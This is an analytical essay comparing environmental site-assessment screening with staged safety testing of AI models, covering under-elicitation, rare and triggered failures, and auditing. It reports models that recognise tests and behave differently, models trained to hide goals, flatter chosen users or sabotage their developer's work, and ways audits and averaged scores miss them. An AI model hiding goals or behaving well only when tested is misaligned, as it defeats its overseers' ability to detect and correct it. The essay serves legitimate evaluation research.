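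The individual cases are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because they probably overrepresent hazards that are dramatic or easy to recognise. Munitions attract attention when a digger hits them, and the day-care centre became national news, but solvent that nobody can smell may go unnoticed for decades.

### The defence of a limited inquiry

Defenders say critics expect too much of records reviews. The Department of Defense told GAO that its first-stage decision was never meant to characterise all the hazards at a site. The same defence applies to Phase I, and to the assessor who left out PFAS in 2021, because the legal purpose of Phase I is to show reasonable care, not to certify land as clean.

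This is a fair defence of the assessor, and punishing assessors for every later discovery would make assessments very expensive. It is less convincing as a defence of relying on the result. GAO pointed out that more than 4,000 of about 6,700 eligible properties never went beyond the Corps' first stage. The people who live on those properties had only that first assessment to rely on, whatever it was intended to do. The defence also does not cover cases where staff did not fully follow their own procedure, as when they judged a site from the air.

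These cases are also somewhat weaker evidence against Phase I than against screening in general. The interviews and records searches that the federal rule requires would probably have prevented the mistake at Camp O'Reilly, and an ordinary search for past uses should have found the thermometer factory. These steps would have helped much less with a suspect location plotted in the wrong place, and not at all with a chemical outside the scope of the inquiry.

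The causes call for different remedies, and none of them is peculiar to land:

| Cause of the miss | Case | Was there a formal Phase I? | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard left no record, or the record gave the wrong place | Spring Valley | No, an Army records search and later a field survey | Tests where nobody expects a hazard, and an independent check of the locations |
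| The screener skipped a step or did not understand a clue | Camp O'Reilly, Fort Casey | No, the Corps' own screening | A list of likely hazards for each type of case, and outside review of the files |
| Someone recorded a warning, but nobody acted on it | Kiddie Kollege | None that ATSDR mentions | A named person who must resolve the warning before the use changes |
| The hazard was not on the list | PFAS | Yes, but the standard did not cover them | A review of cleared cases whenever the list grows |
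| Nobody considered how the hazard could reach people | Solvent vapour | Sometimes, but New York reopened regulators' cleanup decisions | A review of cleared cases whenever someone identifies a new route to harm |

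## Which hazards can a cheap screen of a model miss?

Most of the reasons screens have missed hazards on land also apply to models. A developer may test too briefly to find a hazard, or may have no test for it, just as Phase I assessors once had no duty to look for PFAS. A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that doesn't arise with soil.

### Too little effort to bring out an ability

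Suppose a developer gives a model 20 hacking exercises, with one short attempt at each, and the model fails them all. A determined attacker could reword the instructions, allow more time and more attempts, or give the model a terminal so that it can run code and read the error messages. None of this changes the model, so any improvement shows an ability that the first test missed. An attacker who has the model's weights could also train it further.

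More attempts help for a simple reason. If a model solves an exercise on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. A developer who allowed only one attempt would probably record a failure. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) that hackers can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so one success is enough. They can retry freely against a copy of a program on their own computer, but not against a login page that locks the account after a few failures.

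Wei and colleagues also measured how much a modest effort can improve a freely available model with 32 billion parameters. They tried repeated attempts, longer runs, and instructions that the model revised after each failure. They also had the model redesign its own workflow and trained it on its own successes. With computing equal to eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, they could raise its success rate on exercises from a high school competition by more than 40%. A 40% rise would take a score from 50% to 70%.

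The limit on how many tokens a model may use can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a model's time horizon for hacking, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's chance of completing it falls below 80%. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the time horizon of the best models tested from roughly 2 hours to 14. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. In a study of two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

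The effect varies by field. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with compute limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual. Scores kept rising well past the usual limits in advanced mathematics, computer terminal tasks and difficult academic questions. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within the usual limit. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. In the hacking tests, the models also received feedback on whether they had succeeded. Someone using a model's advice to grow a virus might wait weeks for such feedback, so the hacking results may be a poor guide to biology.

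Newer models generally gain more from a higher token limit than older ones. If a developer keeps a limit suited to last year's models, its screen will therefore become less sensitive as its models improve. A low limit also understates how fast models are improving. For models released over about a year, AISI found that the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

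Raising the token limit on hacking tests need not be expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. But AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week may need billions of tokens, which would be too expensive for a screen that a developer runs on every minor version.

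Anthropic has admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, but it judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low. A member of its stress-testing team gave more detail in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The commenter wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

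This defence is reasonable for a weak model, because a large margin can absorb a large error. It no longer works once models approach the thresholds, as they had by 2025. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because elicitation techniques keep improving after the test.

A developer can at least report whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. If a crew drilling beside the old dry-cleaning machine found more solvent with every metre and stopped at three metres, they would not treat the last sample as the maximum. Likewise, a score that is still rising at the token limit should not be taken as the model's maximum, even if it is below the trigger.

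### OpenAI's worst-case training

The most thorough form of elicitation is to train a model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Earlier developers of such models had often reported how reliably the released version refused unsafe requests. Those results are weak evidence of safety, because users can train the refusals away.

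In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least $1 million worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

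On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After targeted training, the model exceeded the approximate expert baseline of 20%. A developer that had tested only the released version would have learned that it refused such questions, but almost nothing about the model's knowledge. However, the released version refused often on only one of the four main biology tests, so refusals would not have distorted the other results much. Even after the training, the model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

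Training on hacking made little difference. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals could not have helped, because the original model had never refused these tests. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. That may be feasible for an attacker searching publicly available code for flaws, but hundreds of attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

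Overall, the fine-tuned model performed below OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

That conclusion is much better supported than one based on the released version alone, but it does not set an upper limit on how dangerous the model could be. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. But their comparison with rival open models probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger, because they did not give the rivals the same training.

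Worst-case training, like drilling, can find what a surface inspection can't, but it also carries a risk. The study produced a version of the model that would help with biological threats, and OpenAI then had to keep that version secure. Worst-case training also costs too much to repeat for every update. However, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and a developer could include both steps in a cheaper screen.

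### Hazards that nobody has a test for

Better elicitation can't reveal a hazard that no test covers. Under OpenAI's framework, a kind of risk must meet five criteria before the company sets capability thresholds for it. One criterion is that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. The company studies some of the risks that don't meet all five as "research categories", which have no thresholds of their own.

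A screen can miss nuclear risks, which OpenAI says it can't fully study outside a classified setting because much of the relevant expertise is secret. It tests whether its models refuse high-risk requests about weapons, which measures their safeguards but not their knowledge. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its framework after deciding that it didn't fit the criteria, and instead handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations. A model could therefore pass every test in the framework without anyone learning how well it can manipulate voters.

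The rule is sensible because a threshold that nobody can measure would be hard to enforce. But readers who take "below every threshold" to mean "not dangerous" make the same mistake as a buyer who reads a 2021 Phase I report as evidence that a site had no PFAS. The mistake is easier to make with models because, as Stelling and colleagues found, most developers' policies contain almost no commitment to look for unknown risks.

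One partial remedy is to test without a fixed list of hazards. Just as a laboratory can analyse soil for broad categories of chemicals, an evaluator can search a model's behaviour for anything that seems wrong. Anthropic built an AI agent that does this by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that, without being told what to look for, the agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also produced many false leads, which a person had to read through. Researchers had already thought of the planted behaviours, so the agent might do worse on a hazard that nobody has imagined.

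### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a test for the right hazard can miss it if the model misbehaves very rarely. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 uses, at random. The chance that n independent trials contain no dangerous answer is:

P(no failure) = (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

| Trials | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% |
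| 300,000 | 5.0% |

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 100,000, a test with 1,000 queries would miss the failure 99% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, this model would give 10,000 dangerous answers.

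How many failures are acceptable depends on the harm. Ten thousand rude replies a day may be tolerable, but a single complete set of instructions for a weapon may not be. Developers can run 300,000 cheap automated trials, but not 300,000 laboratory studies or day-long hacking exercises.

Jones and colleagues got more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each query would produce the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that fails to produce dangerous instructions in the test may still have a one in a million chance of doing so. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so an evaluator can extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

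For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The rule that Jones and colleagues use divides the size of the exponent by the same factor for each tenfold increase in queries. The factor here is 1.5, because the exponent falls from 6 to 4. The exponent would therefore be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, which is a chance of roughly 1 in 60. The first 1,000 queries would probably have produced no bad answers, but the forecast would still have given a warning.

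When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to help decide where to look harder, but it is a wide margin for a decision about release. Across their main tests, the method underestimated the highest risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so its forecasts may not hold if new kinds of users make different kinds of requests.

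### Failures that need a particular trigger

Some behaviours are rare because they depend on a condition that seldom occurs. A model might behave well with 99,999 users but badly every time with one other. Random trials would miss this as often as they would miss an equally rare failure that occurs by chance, but a tester who guessed the condition would see it on the first attempt. Similarly, at the corner shop, a grid of borings would probably miss a small patch of solvent, but a single hole outside the back door might find it.

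In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. One type of model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An AI investigator that used ordinary conversation often failed to trigger behaviours of this kind.

Another tool worked much better on one such model. It had the model write typical user messages, some of which began by saying that the user worked at Anthropic. When the investigator sent those messages back, the model responded with the excessive praise. Training had left a clue to the condition that triggered the praise in the text the model produced.

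A screen can also detect a rare failure but hide it by averaging the results. Suppose 2,080 of 2,100 test conversations score 2 on a scale of misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and the other 20 score 10. The average is 2.08, barely higher than if every conversation had scored 2. A laboratory makes the same error when it mixes a thin layer of contaminated soil with clean soil and reports one result.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit of five models. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it, and the other two were benign. The audit generated about 2,100 transcripts and clearly flagged only one saboteur. It had caught the other two in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost in the averages and the summary report. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly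 identified all five models within two hours.

The experiment involved only five models and one human auditor, and the sabotage was fairly obvious. The automated audit would also have done better if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. Still, the experiment suggests that sending the worst individual results to a person, even when the average looks normal, would improve a screen with little extra work.

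### Training data that looks harmless

Inspecting a model's training data can miss misalignment. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

OpenAI filtered harmful biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues also found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. A reviewer who had only the two lists of training data would probably have expected gpt-oss to be weaker.

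Both results are a warning against using a clean inventory to skip the tests.

### When a model recognises the test

Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently from in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Test recognition differs from the problem of rare failures because more trials may not help. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 300,000 recognisable trials could be as misleading as 1,000. The site procedure offers no remedy for this, because soil has the same composition whether or not a crew is drilling.

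OpenAI lists the problem among its research categories. If it finds that a model performs differently in tests, it plans either to use elicitation that overcomes the difference or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. The second option, like OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as correct answers, protects against missing a hazard but produces more false alarms. It helps only if someone has already noticed the problem.

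### How much a deeper audit can recover

A second, more intrusive stage can find much of what the screen misses. Worst-case training showed this for abilities hidden behind refusals. For hidden aims, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the aim themselves and so knew the right answer.

Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team of researchers trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and other teams tried to discover it. This is like burying a drum of solvent in a known place and hiring several crews to look for it. The design's main weakness is that people can take part only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

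To get around this, Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea, but when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to success, and an outside evaluator who can only send questions to a model can do neither. Anthropic had also used this challenge while developing the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do in other cases.

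Access to internals looks less useful on the larger set of models in *AuditBench*. With conversation alone, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in about 37% of runs. The best tools raised this above 50% by generating many varied prompts, without using the model's internals. Both figures are generous, because Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of up to ten guesses was right.

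*AuditBench* (2026) reports that tools for examining a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models but hardly changed it in another. Some gains were much larger, such as the rise from 0% to 88% that one tool produced on models trained to argue subtly against AI regulation. Investigators did not always use the evidence that the tools found. Sheshadri and colleagues saw them abandon a useful tool after a few tries, or fail to recognise the right clue among many irrelevant ones.

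*Pando* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its tests, when a model explained its own behaviour faithfully, questioning it worked at least as well as examining its internals. Examining internals helped only when the tool isolated the features that drove the model's decisions. This suggests that access to internals is most valuable when a model's explanations are unreliable and the tools can isolate those features.

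Charnock and colleagues are more confident that deeper access reduces misses, partly because questions alone can't cover all possible inputs. The two views are compatible because they mainly concern different hazards. Charnock and colleagues focus on dangerous abilities, for which deeper access includes further training, a method that clearly worked on gpt-oss in biology. *AuditBench* tested the search for hidden tendencies, where the investigator doesn't know what to look for.

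A clean audit should only moderately lower a developer's estimate of the chance that a model has a hidden tendency. Suppose one model in ten has such a tendency, and an audit detects half of these cases and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, it would catch 50 of the 100 with a hidden tendency and pass the other 950. About 5% of the models that passed would still have one, compared with 10% before the audit.

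## How well do cheap model tests predict costly ones?

In environmental site assessment, an analyst can compare a screen with the costly test that follows it. In Peacock's figures, for example, suspicion of a dry cleaner proved right about half the time. A developer that stages its tests likewise needs to know how well its automated scores predict the results of costly tests. Few studies allow this comparison, because costly tests are rare and most cover only a few models. The best evidence comes from biology, hacking and software development.

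### Biology questions and laboratory work

By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If such scores predict how much a model helps in practice, a beginner with a model should do much better in a laboratory than one without.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the production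 of a virus, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, but a gap that large could be due to chance (P = 0.059). People with models also got further on average, even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, so the result is consistent with no effect.

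Written tests produce very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology question sets from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose about fourfold (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Trials in which people write plans fall between question sets and laboratory work. In 2025, Anthropic had novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Access to a model helped somewhat, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic reported alongside Claude Mythos Preview, 33 PhD-level biologists planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable.

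| Test | Without a model | With a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, novices | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens, novices | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Written plans, PhD-level biologists | 37% | 64% | 1.7 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory, novices | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks, novices | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The rows differ in the people, models and scoring methods used, so only the broad pattern is informative. In that pattern, the benefit of a model shrinks as the test gets closer to practical work.

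Experts had expected a larger effect in the laboratory. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts for the core tasks were 27% with a model and 12% without.

### Was the biology screen a false alarm?

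The trial was too small to establish that the high benchmark scores were a false alarm. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A Phase II laboratory with a 36% detection rate would miss nearly two in three contaminated samples. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that there was probably no large effect.

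Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

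The first explanation implies that a trial of novices can be the wrong second stage for some threats. A trained biologist can spot bad advice and use the rest. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI help for trained biologists, although they need less help to become dangerous.

The trial also took too long to serve as a release test. Participants spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, two new models came out before the study ended, and the paper appeared six months later. Biology evaluations therefore depend heavily on quick screening tests, which developers can rarely check against laboratory trials. The models in the trial are well behind GPT-6 Astra, so the result is weak evidence that today's high-scoring models are harmless.

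### Short hacking challenges and simulated networks

Developers can check a screening test for hacking ability much more often, because no human has to carry out the model's advice. AISI uses short challenges, in which a model attacks a single self-contained system, and cyber ranges, simulated networks in which it must chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps.

Cheap and costly tests agreed fairly well in the spring of 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average scores on AISI's expert-level challenges of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The two higher scorers each completed the costlier test, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* identifies Mythos Preview as the first model to complete it, which implies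 that GPT-5.4 never did. But three models with ten attempts each are weak evidence of a relationship.

The short challenges soon became too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the six longest challenges every time, even with a low token limit. Each would take a human expert at least eight hours. The same version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 did almost as well on the six challenges but completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. That difference may be luck, because two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time.

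Short challenges gave too favourable an impression of open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short challenges, with five attempts at each, and on ranges, with ten attempts. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the challenges but scored below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a range called The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on the challenges and nearly seven months behind on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked a hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

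### Did short tests predict the jump on Zero Energy?

AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It had stronger security than the earlier ranges, and AISI planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

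GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that the true success rates on this cyber range were at least 76% and 78%, respectively. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

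The results don't establish that either model could break into a well-defended company from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and that no security team was watching for intruders. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the gap between the models may be smaller than the results suggest.

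Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides the best evidence on whether cheaper tests predicted this gap. It compares Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tests of different lengths. The table also includes the Zero Energy results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short challenges: attacking a network | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
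| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy | No successes | Success in all 11 completed runs |

The short challenges showed that Astra was better, but did not predict that it would succeed every time where Sol always failed. The longer tests were a much stronger warning, since scores on both more than doubled. Even AISI's earlier range would not have clearly separated the two models, because Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder.

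A simple calculation suggests how a small gain on short tasks can become a large one on a network. If an attack needs n steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, independently and without retries, then:

P(complete attack) = pⁿ

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a 32-step attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 72% of the time, and at 99.9%, 97% of the time. A short suite can hardly distinguish the last two models. With 22 tasks and one attempt at each, the model at 99% would get a perfect score 80% of the time, and the model at 99.9% would get one 98% of the time. Real models can retry or take another route, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it helps explain why success on a range can rise suddenly after scores on short tests have levelled off.

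OpenAI's first-stage judgement was a better predictor than the short challenges alone. In August, OpenAI declined to rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and AISI considers its own results consistent with the later Critical rating. Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed on Zero Energy. OpenAI's categories therefore ranked the two models correctly, although OpenAI had drawn on expert opinion and AISI's range covers only part of what Critical means.

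### Coding scores and developers' time

Capability thresholds for AI research raise a similar question, which is whether a model that does well on programming tests also speeds up skilled people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few randomised trials, run by METR. In it, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

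The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI. Asking users is probably the cheapest way to test a model's usefulness, and here the developers got even the direction of the effect wrong.

The trial had only 16 developers, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general, and its early-2025 tools are far behind current ones. Later workplace data cover more developers but are harder to interpret. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes records that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individuals were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than output. Since nobody assigned AI use at random, other changes in those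 companies could explain part of these increases.

A benchmark that scores whether code passes its tests would count the extra code but not the work of reviewing it. A developer deciding whether its model speeds up AI research could make the same mistake by measuring only how much code the model writes. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster Google works.

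### What each kind of failure means for the trigger

Raising the trigger to reduce a screen's false alarms makes sense when the costly test is reliable and a missed hazard would do little harm. Neither condition holds in biology. The trial could easily have missed a real effect, and a developer that raised the trigger because mid-2025 models gave novices little help would be exposed if newer models gave more.

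A better response is to add a middle test, such as comparing plans written by people with and without the model, and reserve laboratory testing for models that do well on both the question sets and the middle test. This saves money but creates another chance to miss a hazard, because the sensitivities of successive stages multiply. If the question sets flag 95% of dangerous models and the planning test flags 90% of those, nearly 15% of dangerous models never reach the laboratory.

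When a screen misses hazards, lowering the trigger helps only if dangerous models tend to score higher than harmless ones. The calculation for a 32-step attack suggests setting the trigger for short hacking challenges well below a perfect score, because the chance of completing a whole attack may climb steeply between scores of 90% and 99%. Such a trigger would have flagged Sol on network attacks, and Sol then failed on Zero Energy. That false alarm would have been affordable, since a dozen runs would cost only about $5,000 even at the median price of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs.

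A trigger can also miss a hazard if it depends on how much a score has improved rather than on the score. Suppose a developer orders deeper tests only when a model scores at least 10 percentage points higher than the last one. Astra's score rose by 6 points on attacking a network, 15 on finding and exploiting flaws, and 1 on evasion. A developer that relied only on the network attack test or only on the evasion test would have skipped the deeper tests. If the previous model had scored 94%, no new model could have triggered them, because the score could rise by at most 6 points.

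A test that every model passes can no longer distinguish between them, just as a crew can't use a handheld meter to choose where to drill if it reads its maximum at every point on the corner shop's lot. The consequences depend on the kind of trigger. A fixed trigger of 80% would send every new model to the second stage, which is safe but makes the screen pointless. A trigger based on improvement would never fire again, which is far more dangerous because the developer might take the flat scores to mean that nothing had changed.

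Raising a fixed trigger from 80% to 98% does not solve the problem, because much of the remaining difference in scores then comes from luck and faulty questions. A developer has to write harder questions or stop using the test as a screen. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with harder questions, and Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new version leaves room for scores to rise, but a trigger set for the old version does not apply to it. Running older models on the new version would help show what score should count as worrying.

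Hacking tests may need constant replacement. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that the co-founder of Armadin, a company that tests security with AI, said its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Costly tests can also become too easy. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

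Most of the cost of such a range is in building it. Once it exists, a developer could run it on every significant model for a few thousand dollars and use the cheaper screen only for minor updates. Laboratory trials do not get cheaper with repetition in this way, because each new model needs new participants and another eight weeks.

### Why agreement on past models may not last

A screen and a costly test will appear to agree if the comparison covers enough years. Models from 2023 failed nearly everything and those from late 2026 pass a great deal, so scores on almost any two tests of ability will rise together. But a developer needs to know whether the screen can separate dangerous models from harmless ones released in the same year. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, scored similarly on short tests but differently on a range.

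Even a carefully checked trend can fail to predict the next model's performance. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model changed that figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one model was responsible for the trend. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly exceeded it.

New models may also succeed in ways that earlier models did not. On Zero Energy, AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its ranges before. A short challenge that rewards known techniques can't measure that ability, however well its scores matched the range results of earlier models. In biology, the relationship between cheap and costly test results could change even with the same model if novices learn to use models better or a company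 builds an interface that guides them through laboratory work.

Developers can test a screen more fairly by writing down, before each costly test, what result the screen predicts and how confident they are. The biology forecasters did this, so their error is on record. AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer, and Thesis9 reports that it repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. If a developer's predictions are consistently too low, it can lower its trigger before the next model. If they are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, moving the trigger won't help much, and the developer should give the costly test to more of its models.

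## How long does a clean result last, and who answers for a wrong one?

A clean result describes a site or a model on the day somebody examined it. The owner of the corner shop could rent the back room to a furniture-stripping business that uses solvents the month after the assessor's visit. A developer could likewise connect a tested model to new tools. Both fields need a way to decide when a result has expired.

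### When a Phase I assessment expires

The federal rule sets two time limits, and both run backwards from the date on which the buyer acquires title. The buyer must complete the inquiry within one year before that date. Five parts have a shorter limit, and the buyer must complete or update them within 180 days before the purchase:

- the interviews
- the search for cleanup liens
- the review of government records
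- the inspection of the property and the adjoining land
- the environmental professional's signed declaration

Most of these parts concern things that can change, such as whether a tank is leaking or an agency has recorded a lien. Historical records, such as a 1972 street directory that lists a dry cleaner, stay the same.

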